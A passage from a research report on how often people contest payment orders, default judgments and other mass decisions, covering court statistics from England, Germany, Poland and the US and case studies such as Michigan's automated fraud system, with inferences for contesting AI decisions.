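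The Israeli result is harder to apply to objections, because a case could close after the debtor either paid or successfully challenged the debt, and the data do not distinguish between the two. Cohen and Bar-Gill acknowledge that their messages may have led some people to pay debts they should have contested, although the agency's officials thought this probably did not happen often. An organisation would therefore have to count objections separately from other responses to find out whether its notices helped people object to wrong decisions by an AI system. This is an inference from the Israeli study, which dealt only with debts.

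Several newer projects measure participation more directly. Since June 2024, a court in Harris County, Texas, has sent debt defendants a plain-language letter with the lawsuit and again before the hearing. The letter explains what a default judgment is and has a QR code linking to an answer form, according to *Improving Access to Justice for People Sued by Debt Collectors* (2025), in the Poverty Law Conference programme. Texas Appleseed's *Bar Foundation Funds Evaluation of Pilot Program to Improve Engagement* (2025) announced a $20,000 grant to find out whether the letter works.

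Bi (2026), in *Tenant information frictions and default judgments in eviction court*, planned an experiment in Philadelphia to separate two of the reasons tenants facing eviction stay silent. It has three groups of 1,500 cases each. The first receives no text messages, the second receives the date, time and place of the hearing, and the third also learns that tenants who appear in court tend to have fewer formal evictions, more time in the home and less debt to the landlord. If the third group appears more often than the second, some tenants must have known about the hearing but doubted that going would help. The messages were due to end in March 2026, and the registration from that month contains no results. Bernal and Caspi (2026), in *Reducing Barriers to Participation in Eviction Court*, registered a similar trial in Los Angeles that will measure how many tenants file an answer and how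 many lose by default.

### After the deadline

A defendant who discovers an order too late needs another way to contest it. In Germany, a late objection to the payment order counts as an objection to the enforcement order if the court has already issued one. If she also misses the deadline for objecting to the enforcement order, she can ask the court to accept her objection anyway, but she must show that the delay was not her fault and apply within two weeks after whatever prevented her from objecting has ended.

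Polish law distinguishes between a defendant who could not answer and one whom the court never properly notified. According to *Elektroniczne Postępowanie Upominawcze*, a defendant who could not answer because she was in hospital, for example, has one week after the obstacle ends to ask for a new deadline, and must send her objection with the request. A defendant who first hears of the case from a bailiff, because the order went to the wrong address, can challenge the order's enforceability and ask the court to serve it again at the right address, after which she can object as if the first letter had never been sent.

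English law gives less protection to people who have moved. A claim sent to the last known address can count as properly served if the claimant had no reason to think the defendant had moved. The defendant must then apply to set the judgment aside, usually for a fee, and generally has to persuade the court that her defence is worth hearing. A German defendant in the same position would have to explain why she missed the deadline, but not why she disputes the debt.

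Until *eco cosmetics* (2014), it was long unclear whether the European regulation's exceptional review covered orders that the court had never properly served. In that case, defendants had objected late to orders from a Berlin court and said that they no longer lived at the addresses in question. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that if service does not meet the regulation's minimum standards, the 30 days for objecting do not begin to run and the exceptional review does not apply. Instead, national law must let the defendant show that service was defective. If she succeeds, the declaration that made the order enforceable is invalid.

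An organisation could adopt the same rule for an AI system that cuts off benefits, starting the time for objecting only when there was adequate proof that the notice had arrived. This, too, is an inference. The drawbacks are that the organisation would need a second way of reaching people who do not respond to the first, and some of its decisions would remain open for a long time.

Few people use late remedies. Only about 1 per cent of people with default judgments in Philadelphia ask the court to reopen the case, although Karbeling and Hemmons found that it usually agreed when the defendant had been confused about the procedure. The notice of the judgment did not mention that defendants could ask. In California, defendants can protect part of their wages and savings from collection, but they have to file a claim with the court first. The Pew Charitable Trusts report that only 3 per cent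 of those whose money was being taken filed one, even though they had a strong financial reason to do so.

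## How many orders are contested and how many reach trial

Since few defendants use late remedies, the outcome of most claims depends on whether the defendant objects in time. The clearest figures come from England and Wales. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Civil Justice Statistics Quarterly* (2026), claimants brought 1,938,000 claims of all kinds in the county court in 2025. Defendants contested 279,000 claims that year, equal to 14.4 per cent of the new claims, and 54,000 cases went to trial, equal to 2.8 per cent. Of the 1.2 million judgments, 93 per cent were default judgments. In *County Courts*, a written answer to a parliamentary question, the justice minister, Sarah Sackman (2026), similarly said that only about 3 per cent of cases end at a final hearing.

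Germany's official figures cover payment-order procedures and the lawsuits that follow them, but not the objections in between. There were 4,805,438 procedures in 2019, according to *Erforschung der Ursachen des Rückgangs der Eingangszahlen bei den Zivilgerichten* (Ekert, Meller-Hannich and colleagues, 2023), a study for the federal justice ministry of why Germans bring fewer lawsuits than they used to. That year, the courts completed 320,970 civil cases that had begun with a payment order.

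Two large German states have published newer figures. Bavaria had 710,307 procedures in 2025 (Bayerisches Staatsministerium der Justiz, *Justizstatistik in Zivilsachen, Familiensachen, Straf- und Bußgeldverfahren sowie in Ermittlungsverfahren*, 2026). North Rhine-Westphalia had 1,802,138, according to a yearly count by the state's justice ministry (JM NRW, *Geschäftsentwicklung der Mahnsachen vor den Amtsgerichten*).

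In the table, each percentage is a share of the cases begun in the same period, unless the entry gives another basis. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Place and period | Cases begun | Contested | Went to a full trial | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, all claims, 2025 | 1,938,000 | 279,000 (14.4%) | 54,000 (2.8%) | Median to trial: 39.3 weeks for small claims, 60.7 for others |
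| England and Wales, all claims, April–June 2026 | 571,250 | 82,000 (14.4%) | 12,000 (2.1%) | Median to trial: 41 weeks for small claims, 55.9 for others |
| England and Wales, money claims only, October–December 2025 | 388,000 | 45,000 (11.6%) | – | – |
| Germany, 2005 | 8,567,016 | – | 824,729 (9.6%) | – |
| Germany, 2019 | 4,805,438 | – | 320,970 (6.7%) | – |
| Bavaria, 2025 | 710,307 | – | 36,287 (5.1%) | Average for all civil cases: 4.1 months in local courts, 10.4 in regional courts |
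| North Rhine-Westphalia, 2025 | 1,802,138 | – | – | – |
| Stuttgart payment-order court, since 1982 | About 30 million | – | – | Average to enforcement order: 42 days |
| Poland's electronic court | – | About 3% of orders (2011) | – | Average wait: 49 days (2025) |
| European order, reported in 2015 | – | About 4% of orders in Austria, over 50% in Greece | – | – |

These percentages do not track individual cases. Many of the English trials held in 2025, for example, arose from claims made in 2024, when there were only 1,731,000 claims. The 2025 trials would be 3.1 per cent of that total, instead of 2.8.

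The German and English trial figures also measure different things. The German column includes every completed case that moved to ordinary proceedings, even if the parties settled it by letter, while the English column includes only cases that reached a trial hearing.

### Debts and accidents in the English figures

The English rate of 14.4 per cent covers accident and eviction cases as well as unpaid bills. For the last quarter of 2025, the Ministry of Justice gives separate figures for money claims, the closest English equivalent to a payment order. Claimants brought 388,000 of them and defendants contested 45,000, or 11.6 per cent. Claimants also brought 22,000 claims for damages, mostly for injuries and other losses, and defendants contested 15,000 of those, or 68 per cent. Damages claims made up about 5 per cent of all claims and 23 per cent of all defences.

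The number of claims has since grown quickly. Legal Futures' *Record number of claims lodged at the county court* (2026) reports 571,250 claims for April to June 2026, the most in any quarter since the ministry began publishing quarterly figures in 2009. Claims for less than £500 rose 21 per cent in a year, to 245,000. The ministry thought unpaid charges for parking on private land had probably driven the increase in money and damages claims.

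The increase in small claims has not so far lowered the overall rate of defence, even though people might be more likely to ignore claims for such small sums. The Law Gazette (2026) reports 82,000 defended claims for the same quarter, again 14.4 per cent. A year earlier the rate was 14.1 per cent, based on the 512,000 claims and 72,000 defences in the Ministry of Justice's *Civil Justice Statistics Quarterly* (2025). The extra defences may have come from other kinds of case.

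### Estimating the German objection rate

The German figure of 6.7 per cent is the share of payment orders that turned into lawsuits. It is lower than the objection rate because many objections never lead to a lawsuit. If the garage gives up after its customer objects, her objection stops the claim but is not counted in the 320,970 cases.

The available numbers set rough limits. Each of those cases required an objection, so the objection rate is unlikely to be much below 7 per cent. The upper limit comes from the Stuttgart court, which has issued more than 20 million enforcement orders in about 30 million procedures since 1982, according to the Statistisches Landesamt Baden-Württemberg. Because an objection in the first two weeks prevents an enforcement order, such objections can have stopped no more than about a third of the procedures. That third must also include defendants who paid, claimants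 who gave up and orders that the post could not deliver, so the true rate is probably well below a third. The two limits come from different places and periods, so this range is only an estimate.

Objections to the enforcement order are easier to measure because they all go to a trial court. In 2025, Bavarian courts completed 36,287 cases that had begun as payment orders. In 7,905 of them, or 22 per cent, the claimant had already obtained an enforcement order. If two thirds of Bavarian procedures lead to an enforcement order, as in Stuttgart, fewer than 2 per cent of those orders draw an objection. Without a second objection period, the defendants who object at this stage would have needed an excuse for missing the first.

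Another weakness of the Bavarian figures is that cases cross state lines. A creditor in Munich who sues a customer in Hamburg may start in a Bavarian payment-order court and finish in a Hamburg trial court, and other cases move into Bavaria from elsewhere. The national figures largely avoid this problem.

Nationally, the share of payment orders that became lawsuits fell from 9.6 per cent in 2005 to 6.7 per cent in 2019. Defendants may have objected less often, or claimants may have given up more often after an objection. Ekert and colleagues suggest that people may avoid the courts because of the cost of litigation. In a dispute over 500 euros or less, the loser pays about 450 euros in court and lawyers' fees if the case ends in a judgment. This gives a creditor with a small claim good reason to drop it after an objection, but it also gives a defendant who knows about the costs a reason not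 to object. The two totals are not enough to determine which effect was stronger.

The number of procedures fell by 44 per cent over those years, even faster than the number of ordinary lawsuits. It has since recovered in at least one state, North Rhine-Westphalia, where it reached a low of 1,272,211 in 2021 and then rose by 42 per cent in four years. The national total for 2019 may therefore understate the current workload.

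### From 3 per cent in Poland to over half in Greece

Defendants in Poland's electronic court contested about 3 per cent of orders in 2011, the court's second year. For the European order for payment, the share contested ranged from about 4 per cent in Austria to over 50 per cent in Greece, according to the European Commission's 2015 report. These differences could have several causes.

The effort of objecting explains the differences in objection rates poorly. Objecting takes less work in Poland than in England, yet the Polish rate was only about a quarter of the English rate for money claims. The European order is an even better test, since defendants in Austria and Greece use the same form and have the same deadline. National law can add a fee, but a fee alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 4 and 50 per cent. Effort can still matter among people facing similar claims, as it probably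 did in the Boston experiment.

The kind of claim explains more. In England the same courts handle money claims and damages claims, but defendants contest damages claims almost six times as often. After a car accident, the parties can argue about who was at fault, how badly someone was hurt and what the injury is worth, while an unpaid phone bill often leaves nothing to argue about. Legal help may also account for part of the difference, since lawyers represented both sides in 87 per cent of contested damages claims and 25 per cent of contested money claims.

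The European order excludes most accident claims, but contract debts vary too. A supplier whose foreign customer says the goods arrived damaged is more likely to meet an objection than a company collecting membership fees. If Austrian courts mostly receive routine bills and Greek courts mostly receive trade disputes, their rates would differ even if defendants in both countries behaved the same way. This explanation is plausible, but the rates alone cannot confirm it. A court with few cases can also have an extreme rate by chance. If it issues 20 orders in a year, 11 objections would put its rate above half.

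Poland's 2011 objection rate of 3 per cent is a poor guide to what defendants there do today. Deemed delivery probably lowered the rate, because people who had moved away counted as not objecting. The later exclusion of very old debts could have moved it either way, since those debtors had a good defence but often did not know about it. Defendants also have a stronger reason to object now that an objection closes the electronic case.

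### What happens after an objection

England and Wales had about one trial for every five defended claims in 2025. According to the Ministry of Justice, defended cases generally go to trial unless the parties settle or the claimant withdraws. Most defended cases must therefore end in one of those two ways, but the ministry's bulletin does not give separate totals for them. The difference matters to the defendant because a settlement may require her to pay most of the debt, while a withdrawal usually leaves her paying nothing.

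Mediation accounts for only a small part of these endings, though the courts are making it a standard step in claims of up to £10,000. Monthly figures from HM Courts and Tribunals Service (HMCTS, 2026) show about 297,000 defences, 118,000 referrals to mediation and 85,000 mediations from August 2025 to July 2026. The parties settled in about 23,600 mediations, or 28 per cent, which is equal to 8 per cent of the number of defences. Many more cases must have ended through private agreements or because the claimant gave up.

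Some people who respond to a claim admit that they owe the money. In the last quarter of 2025, 10,000 English judgments, or 3 per cent, followed such an admission. HMCTS counts people who admit only part of a debt among its defences. The garage's customer might accept 450 euros of her bill and dispute the remaining 150, and she would be counted together with defendants who deny the whole debt.

For Germany, the Bayerisches Staatsministerium der Justiz publishes a detailed breakdown of how all first-instance civil cases end. Only 24 per cent of cases in the local courts, which generally hear the smaller claims, and 17 per cent in the regional courts began as payment orders.

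| How Bavarian civil cases ended in 2025 | Local courts (111,681 cases) | Regional courts (53,819 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment after a dispute | 25.2% | 24.7% |
| Settlement in court | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| Default judgment | 15.9% | 11.7% |
| Both sides declared the dispute over, and the judge decided only the costs | 15.9% | 4.4% |
| Claimant withdrew the claim | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| Defendant accepted the claim, or claimant waived it | 5.9% | 1.8% |
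| Parties let the case rest | 3.4% | 8.7% |
| Defendant withdrew an objection | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| Other endings, including transfers | 6.2% | 10.5% |

A quarter of the cases ended with a judge deciding a real dispute. Default judgments are still common at this stage, and a defendant who objected to a payment order can also lose by default. She needed only a signature to object and bring her case before a judge, but in the trial she has to answer the claimant's arguments and attend any hearing.

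Few defendants formally withdraw an objection. There were 1,239 withdrawals across both types of court. Even if all of them had come from payment-order cases, they would be about 3 per cent of those cases.

Most local court cases also ended without a hearing. Judges held one in 28 per cent of them and heard evidence in only 5 per cent. Mr Schneider's judge, who heard both the furniture salesman and Mrs Schneider, examined his case unusually thoroughly. Regional courts held hearings in 52 per cent of their cases. If cases that began as payment orders had hearings at these rates, about 12,400 of them had one in Bavaria in 2025, or 1.7 per cent of the year's payment-order procedures. This is fairly close to the English trial rate of 2.8 per cent.

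### Who wins

The Bavarian statistics record who had to pay the court costs, but not who won. The loser normally pays in Germany, so who paid is a reasonable substitute for who lost. In the local courts, defendants bore all or most of the costs in 83 per cent of the decisions on costs, and claimants did in 14 per cent. Most of the remaining decisions split the costs equally.

These figures overstate how often claimants win a real dispute. They include default judgments, cases in which the defendant accepted the claim, and cases that both sides declared over, often because the defendant had paid. There were 42,064 cases of these three kinds, including a few in which the claimant waived the claim. On the extreme assumption that defendants bore all the costs in every one of these cases, defendants would have borne all the costs in about 52 per cent of the other 34,855 decisions, and claimants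 in about 26 per cent. Claimants would still have won more often than they lost, but by a much smaller margin.

Nearly a third of the local court cases ended without a decision on costs, so their winners are unknown. The mix of cases is also a problem, because 18 per cent were air passengers' claims, typically brought by travellers against airlines. A traveller who wins compensation for a cancelled flight raises the claimants' success rate, but that has little bearing on the chances of someone who disputes a garage bill.

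Claimants did worse in the regional courts, where they bore all or most of the costs in 38 per cent of the decisions. Larger claims may leave more to argue about, and they give defendants more reason to pay for a good defence. In the local courts, only the claimant had a lawyer in 41 per cent of cases, while only the defendant had one in 2 per cent. The English figures for defended claims are almost the same, at 41 and 3 per cent. These figures cannot show how much difference the lawyers made, because people with stronger cases may be more willing to hire one.

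### How long a contested case takes

Among claims that went to trial in England and Wales in 2025, the median wait was 39.3 weeks for small claims and 60.7 weeks for larger and more complex ones, according to Legal Futures' *"We're making progress" says minister as county court delays fall* (2026). By the second quarter of 2026, the median had risen to 41 weeks for small claims and fallen to 55.9 weeks for the others. The means were higher, at 48.5 and 69.1 weeks, because a minority of cases take much longer. Both means were still about nine weeks above their level at the end of 2019, before the Covid-19 pandemic.

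These waiting times cover only cases that reached trial, so they leave out disputes that ended early in mediation and don't show how many people are still waiting. Sackman told parliament that the government holds no data on the county court's outstanding caseload. She argued that the figure would not be a meaningful measure of demand, since most cases end without a final hearing. That is a fair objection to counting every open claim, but the government could count only the contested cases waiting for a trial. The courts' experience suggests that an organisation that lets people contest an AI system's decisions would need a similar count, because a growing queue would show that objections were exceeding its review capacity.

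In Bavaria, cases that ended in a contested judgment took an average of 6.3 months in local courts and 16.1 months in regional courts. If the garage's customer objects and neither side gives way, the garage will probably wait more than six months for a judgment, compared with about six weeks for an uncontested enforcement order.

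## Wrong decisions that nobody contests

When nobody objects to a wrong payment order, the error goes uncaught, and the order looks the same as a correct one in the figures on objections and trials. Someone can find the error only by reviewing a decision that everybody else regards as closed, and courts and agencies seldom do this without a special reason.

Five procedures give some idea of how often errors stand because nobody objects. Only the first, on German instalment loans, involves payment orders. American debt judgments are similar, because there too the claimant normally wins if the defendant does nothing. The other three involve different kinds of mass decisions: convictions for fare evasion in England and Wales, findings of benefit fraud in Michigan, and American health insurers' refusals to cover treatment.

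### Expensive loans in Germany

In the 1970s and 1980s, some German banks that specialised in instalment loans charged more than twice the market interest rate. German courts came to treat many of these contracts as void, so the borrower had to repay the principal but owed no interest. If a borrower who did not know this let both deadlines pass, the bank held a final enforcement order for interest she did not owe.

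In 1987, the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, held that an enforcement order becomes as final as a judgment, even though no judge has examined the claim. But it allowed a borrower to stop the bank from enforcing a wrong order if the bank knew the order was wrong and had acted contrary to good morals. The bank's choice of procedure could be contrary to good morals if the bank could have recognised that a judge would reject the claim based on its own allegations, but avoided that judge by applying for a payment order and then profited from the borrower's silence.

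Parliament had abolished the check of those allegations in payment-order cases ten years earlier. In effect, the Court was asking what that check would have revealed.

To use this remedy, each borrower had to find out that her contract was void, probably from a lawyer or a debt adviser, and then take the bank to court. The rulings don't show how many other borrowers went on paying. Parliament dealt with the problem at the source in the Consumer Credit Act of 1990, which introduced the interest-rate limit for payment orders.

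### Debt judgments in the United States

Creditors filed about 2 million debt lawsuits in American courts in 2022, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts (2024), and the true number may be as high as 4.7 million because court data do not identify all of them. *How Debt Collectors Are Transforming the Business of State Courts* (The Pew Charitable Trusts, 2020) reviewed studies from several jurisdictions and concluded that more than 70 per cent of such cases had ended in default judgments. *To Reform Debt Collection Litigation, Courts Need Better Data* (The Pew Charitable Trusts, 2022) gives a maximum of 82 per cent. But in the consumer cases examined in Spector's *Debts, Defaults and Details* (2011), default was not the most common outcome, and people who made even a minimal effort often did considerably better.

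Many of the claimants are debt buyers, which purchase unpaid accounts from banks and other creditors for a fraction of their face value. They may know little about the debts they sue over. In 2013 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a study of nine of the largest debt buyers, which made up more than 75 per cent of the industry. Most of their purchase contracts stated that the seller did not guarantee the accuracy of the information. Buyers also did not learn whether a consumer had already disputed the debt. The Center for Responsible Lending, an advocacy group, cites an FTC analysis in which only 6 per cent of the accounts that some of the largest buyers acquired in 2009 came with any documents.

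Consumers disputed 3.2 per cent of the debts each year, or about 1 million, according to Consumerist's *8 Things We Learned From FTC Report On Debt-Buyers* (2013). The trade publication insideARM said the disputes were about collecting from the wrong person or for the wrong amount. The buyers told the FTC that they had verified about half of the disputed debts, which leaves around 500,000 a year unverified.

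These figures do not show how many debts were wrong. A consumer who disputes a debt may be mistaken, and the FTC did not examine whether the information buyers used in court was accurate. Tomio Narita, writing for the industry on insideARM, argued that the study contained no evidence that any buyer had used inaccurate information. His criticism is fair to anyone who counts all 500,000 unverified debts as errors, but inaccurate information is also hard to find if nobody checks it.

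In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 debt-buyer cases from 2023 and 2024 in which the Los Angeles court had entered default judgment. California requires debt buyers to file documents about the debt, and court staff are supposed to check them even if the defendant doesn't respond. Three law students independently checked each file against seven legal requirements, and the researchers used the majority's answer.

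In 4 per cent of the cases, the court should have refused the judgment, for example because the debt was too old or the buyer had not proved that it owned the debt. In 10 per cent, it should have reduced the amount because the creditor was asking for more than in its original complaint. In 32 per cent, the creditor should first have corrected errors, such as missing proof of the debtor's last known address.

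The court's lawyers spend about four minutes on a case, while the students needed 14 on average. The court receives up to 30,000 of these requests a year, so an error rate of 4 per cent would mean about 1,200 judgments that it should have refused. But the sample had only 188 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 8 per cent.

The audit measured whether the paperwork met the legal requirements, not whether the defendant owed the money. Someone whose debt is too old to sue over may well have borrowed the money, and a complete file could name someone whose identity was stolen to open the account. Still, a defendant whose debt was too old to sue over had a good defence and lost because neither she nor the court noticed it.

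Evaluations by the Debt Collection Lab, a research group at Princeton, found that requiring more documents had mixed results. A 2014 California law reduced default judgments for at least a few years and delayed judgments in debt buyers' cases by ten weeks. Similar rules in Texas had no significant effect on filings, dismissals or the amounts awarded. In Connecticut's small claims court, many creditors did not comply. Virginia and Washington passed laws in 2026 that also require courts to confirm the documents, but The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026) warns that courts in states with comparable rules may not be evaluating the documents thoroughly.

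Software may make that evaluation more realistic. Worledge and colleagues built a tool that uses a large language model to check each requirement and quote the relevant passages from the file. They asked 66 law students to review cases with or without it. Students with the tool judged the average requirement correctly about 5 percentage points more often and took about a quarter less time. They also wrongly rejected 9 per cent of sound cases over supposedly fatal defects, compared with 18 per cent without the tool. Only 11 reviews in each group involved a truly fatal defect. Students caught nine with the tool and eight without it, a difference too small to mean much. Both groups did far better than the court, which had refused none of a random sample of 92 requests on these grounds, although six had fatal defects.

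### Rail fares in England and Wales

The Single Justice Procedure, introduced in 2015, lets a magistrate decide minor criminal cases on paper. The defendant receives a notice and can enter a plea, usually online. If she pleads not guilty, the case goes to an ordinary hearing (Peters, 2024, *Fare evasion cases quashed*). If she does not answer, the magistrate can convict her on the prosecution's written evidence.

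Several rail companies used this procedure to prosecute passengers for travelling without paying under an 1889 law, although the procedure did not apply to that law. In August 2024 the chief magistrate, Paul Goldspring, declared six test cases void. The BBC's *Thousands of train fare prosecutions to be quashed* reports that the ruling affected as many as 74,000 prosecutions. The Railway Magazine's *Over 28,000 fare evasion prosecutions dropped* reports that Northern alone had brought 28,631 between August 2020 and May 2024, more than 20 a day, and that Goldspring voided them in a two-minute hearing. The last 500 cases were voided in January 2025, according to Heart's *Hundreds of train fare evasion cases quashed after unlawful prosecutions* (2025).

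Goldspring overturned the convictions because the companies had used the wrong procedure. He did not find that the passengers were innocent, and many had probably travelled without a valid ticket. RAIL's *Court ruling quashes SJP fare-dodging convictions* (2024) reports that the passengers were still entitled to get their fines and costs back. The published totals do not separate passengers who pleaded guilty from those who never replied, so the share that contested the charge is unknown.

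Objections were never likely to expose this mistake, because passengers know whether they had a ticket, but hardly anyone knows which criminal laws allow a magistrate to decide on paper. The magistrates missed it too, although they knew more law and were looking at the individual cases. The error was the same every time, so a program that compared the law named in the charge with a list of permitted ones could have caught it on the first day. That also made the error easy to undo, since nobody had to examine what each passenger had done.

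### Unemployment fraud in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency had to go through its cases one by one. From October 2013 to August 2015, a computer system called MiDAS decided on its own whether people had obtained unemployment benefits by fraud. When it found a discrepancy in someone's records, it sent them a questionnaire, often to an online account they had stopped using after returning to work. If they did not reply, the system could treat their silence as grounds for finding fraud.

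Even a German payment order requires a claimant who asserts that the defendant owes a particular debt, but MiDAS both raised the accusation and decided it. Some innocent people received fines of tens of thousands of dollars, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

The system flagged 53,633 cases in this period. Under federal pressure, the agency reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965 (93 per cent), according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). Congressman Sander Levin then demanded a review of all the automated findings, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

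The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency then reviewed about 28,000 further cases, in which people had played some part, according to Government Technology. By May 2017 it had reversed 47.5 per cent of the cases it had reviewed that year, according to its announcement *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The lower rate suggests that human involvement prevented some errors, though the two groups of cases may also have differed in other ways. A procedure that gets nearly half of its fraud findings wrong is still very bad. When the review ended in August, the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to its announcement *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

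Some people had already appealed. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that, according to the state auditor, the fraud finding was upheld in only 8 per cent of appeals. The auditor also criticised the agency for notices so inadequate that people could not appeal in time.

The reversal rate on appeal was 92 per cent, almost the same as the 93 per cent in the agency's later review. In Michigan, the people who objected therefore seem to have had cases little better than those of the people who stayed silent, although the review may have included some of the appealed cases. The high success rate of the early appeals was a good warning about the findings that nobody contested, and the agency could have acted on it much sooner.

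### Treatment refusals in Medicare Advantage

A high overturn rate is harder to interpret in American health insurance. Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older Americans. Almost all members need the insurer's approval before receiving certain expensive treatments, and some insurers use AI to help review the requests. A refusal stands unless the patient or her doctor appeals.

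In 2024 insurers decided 52.8 million requests and refused 4.1 million of them in full or in part, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients and doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the refusals (roughly 470,000), up from 7.5 per cent in 2019. The insurers reversed their decision, at least partly, in 80.7 per cent of the appeals (roughly 380,000). About 3.6 million refusals were never appealed.

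An insurer whose denial is reversed on appeal may have decided correctly on the information it had. KFF, which researches health policy, points out that the original request may have lacked documents that the doctor supplied later. The patient still waited longer for treatment she was entitled to, and a patient in the same position who did not appeal may never have received it.

Appeal and success rates also vary greatly between insurers. Kaiser's members and their doctors appealed only 1.6 per cent of refusals and won 51 per cent of those appeals, while people insured with CVS appealed 19.9 per cent. At Centene, 95.5 per cent of appeals succeeded. In the public Medicare scheme, which requires approval for far fewer services, only 28.7 per cent of first-level appeals succeeded in 2022.

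KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 the six largest Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67 per cent of the refusals that people appealed. This figure leaves out smaller insurers and urgent requests, so the rate has not necessarily fallen from 80.7 per cent. Insurers did not have to publish how many appeals they received, so the latest appeal rate is still the one for 2024.

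In the other two markets that KFF examined, the overturn rates for 2025 were lower, at 47 per cent in Medicaid plans for people on low incomes and 43 per cent in plans from the federal insurance marketplace. One possible reason is that when a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, which may encourage the insurer to consider the appeal more carefully. The other two markets have no such automatic step. An overturn rate can therefore reflect how seriously a reviewer takes appeals as well as how bad the original decisions were.

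### How far these cases carry over

| Case | Kind of decision | Number | Share contested | How errors emerged | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive German loans | Payment order | Unknown | None in time | Borrowers later challenged enforcement | Individual borrowers could stop enforcement |
| Los Angeles debt cases | Default judgment | Up to 30,000 requests a year | About 6% | Audit of 188 files | No reopened judgments reported |
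| English and Welsh rail fares | Criminal conviction | Up to 74,000 | Unknown | Six test cases | Convictions void, money to be repaid |
| Michigan fraud findings | Automated agency decision | 53,633 | Unknown | Agency reviewed its files | More than $20.8 million in refunds |
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | Insurer's refusal | 4.1 million | 11.5% | Appeals | About 380,000 refusals reversed |

The Los Angeles audit is the best guide to how often errors go uncaught in debt cases, because the researchers sampled cases without knowing whether they contained errors. But it covers only cases brought by debt buyers in one court, and that court at least looks at documents, unlike a German payment-order court. On the other hand, objecting is easier in Germany, so more of the people with a good defence may object.

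The German loans, the rail fares and the Michigan findings are well known because they went badly wrong, so the 93 per cent from Michigan should not be taken as a typical error rate for automated decisions. The cases are more useful for learning which kinds of error go uncorrected. German borrowers and rail passengers could not recognise the legal mistake, and many people in Michigan did not receive a notice that would have let them respond. Other procedures can have the same weaknesses even if their decisions are usually right.

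Medicare Advantage differs from the rest because a doctor can object on the patient's behalf. Doctors know the treatment and deal with insurers regularly, whereas most debt defendants do not deal regularly with courts. Nearly nine in ten refusals still go without an appeal, which suggests that expert help does not by itself lead people to object, although many doctors may have agreed with the refusal or found another treatment.

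### Who stays silent

In American debt cases, uncaught errors probably fall unevenly on the population, because some people are less likely to object than others. Jiménez, Johnson Raba and colleagues (2024), in *California Debt Collection Lawsuits, Geography, Credit, and Race/Ethnicity*, studied 35,914 cases from four Californian counties between 2017 and 2020. In all of them, a process server had reported delivering the papers. Only 5.9 per cent of defendants responded, and 70 per cent of the cases ended in default judgment. Most of the rest were dismissed, probably after an agreement out of court.

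The court records do not give defendants' ethnicity, so the researchers estimated it from surname and neighbourhood. They found response rates of 8.3 per cent for Asian defendants and 4.8 per cent for Hispanic defendants. The default judgment rate was 74 per cent for Black defendants, 72 per cent for Hispanic defendants, 67 per cent for White defendants and 66 per cent for Asian defendants.

The default rate was also about 3 percentage points higher, and the response rate about 1 point lower, in neighbourhoods where the median household income was below $50,000. Areas with more college graduates had fewer defaults. But the response rate among Hispanic defendants was still lower after the researchers accounted for neighbourhood income and the share of families with children. Language could partly explain this, since defendants have to understand a lawsuit written in English, but the researchers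 had no data on the languages people spoke.

Older studies show similar patterns. The Pew Charitable Trusts reported in 2020 that 95 per cent of people in New York City with default judgments over debts lived in low- or moderate-income neighbourhoods. In St. Louis, Chicago and Newark, the rate of judgments was nearly twice as high in mostly Black neighbourhoods as in mostly White ones, even after researchers accounted for income.

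These differences do not prove that more of the judgments against poor or minority defendants are wrong. People with little money may be more likely to owe a debt they cannot pay and to see no point in answering. But there is some reason for concern. Debt buyers and other third-party collectors brought 52 per cent of the cases against Hispanic defendants in California, compared with about 40 per cent of those against White defendants. Jiménez and colleagues also found that Hispanic defendants were the least likely to respond, so the people who object least face more of the claims that tend to have the weakest paperwork.

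Response rates differ far more between defendants with and without a lawyer than between income or ethnic groups. Only 3.3 per cent of the Californian defendants had a lawyer, and those without one responded in 2.9 per cent of cases. The overall response rate was 5.9 per cent, so more than nine in ten defendants with a lawyer must have responded, and they must account for about half of all responses. The Pew Charitable Trusts cite a study of more than 165,000 cases, which found that 53 per cent of Utah defendants with a lawyer won their cases between 2015 and 2017, against 19 per cent of those without.

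As with the Bavarian figures, part of this difference may reflect only who hires a lawyer. But a lawyer knows defences that the client does not. In most American states, for example, a court considers whether a debt is too old only if the defendant raises the point.

### Most unopposed debts are probably owed

Creditors can reply that most defendants who don't respond owe the money and know it, which is probably true for ordinary debts. All 188 files in the Los Angeles audit contained a contract or account statement showing that the defendant had agreed to the debt, and a sworn declaration from someone who knew the records. About 96 per cent of the files had no defect that should have prevented a judgment.

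The outcomes of contested cases also suggest that most uncontested claims are justified. Defendants who object should have better defences on average than those who do not, yet claimants still win more often than they lose in Bavaria's local courts, and most Utah defendants without a lawyer lost. If most contested claims are justified, uncontested claims are likely to be justified even more often. This argument is weaker where people stay silent because they never received the papers or could not recognise a defence.

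Collection after judgment also suggests that many defendants are short of money. In California, creditors ask for permission to seize property or wages in about half of the cases they win, and many of these attempts bring in nothing. A presiding judge in Arizona told researchers from The Pew Charitable Trusts that some defendants give up because they cannot afford to pay.

But a person can owe a debt and still owe less than the amount on the order. If the garage's customer owes only 450 of the 600 euros and doesn't object, she loses 150 euros. In Los Angeles, judgments for too much money were more than twice as common as judgments that the court should have refused outright.

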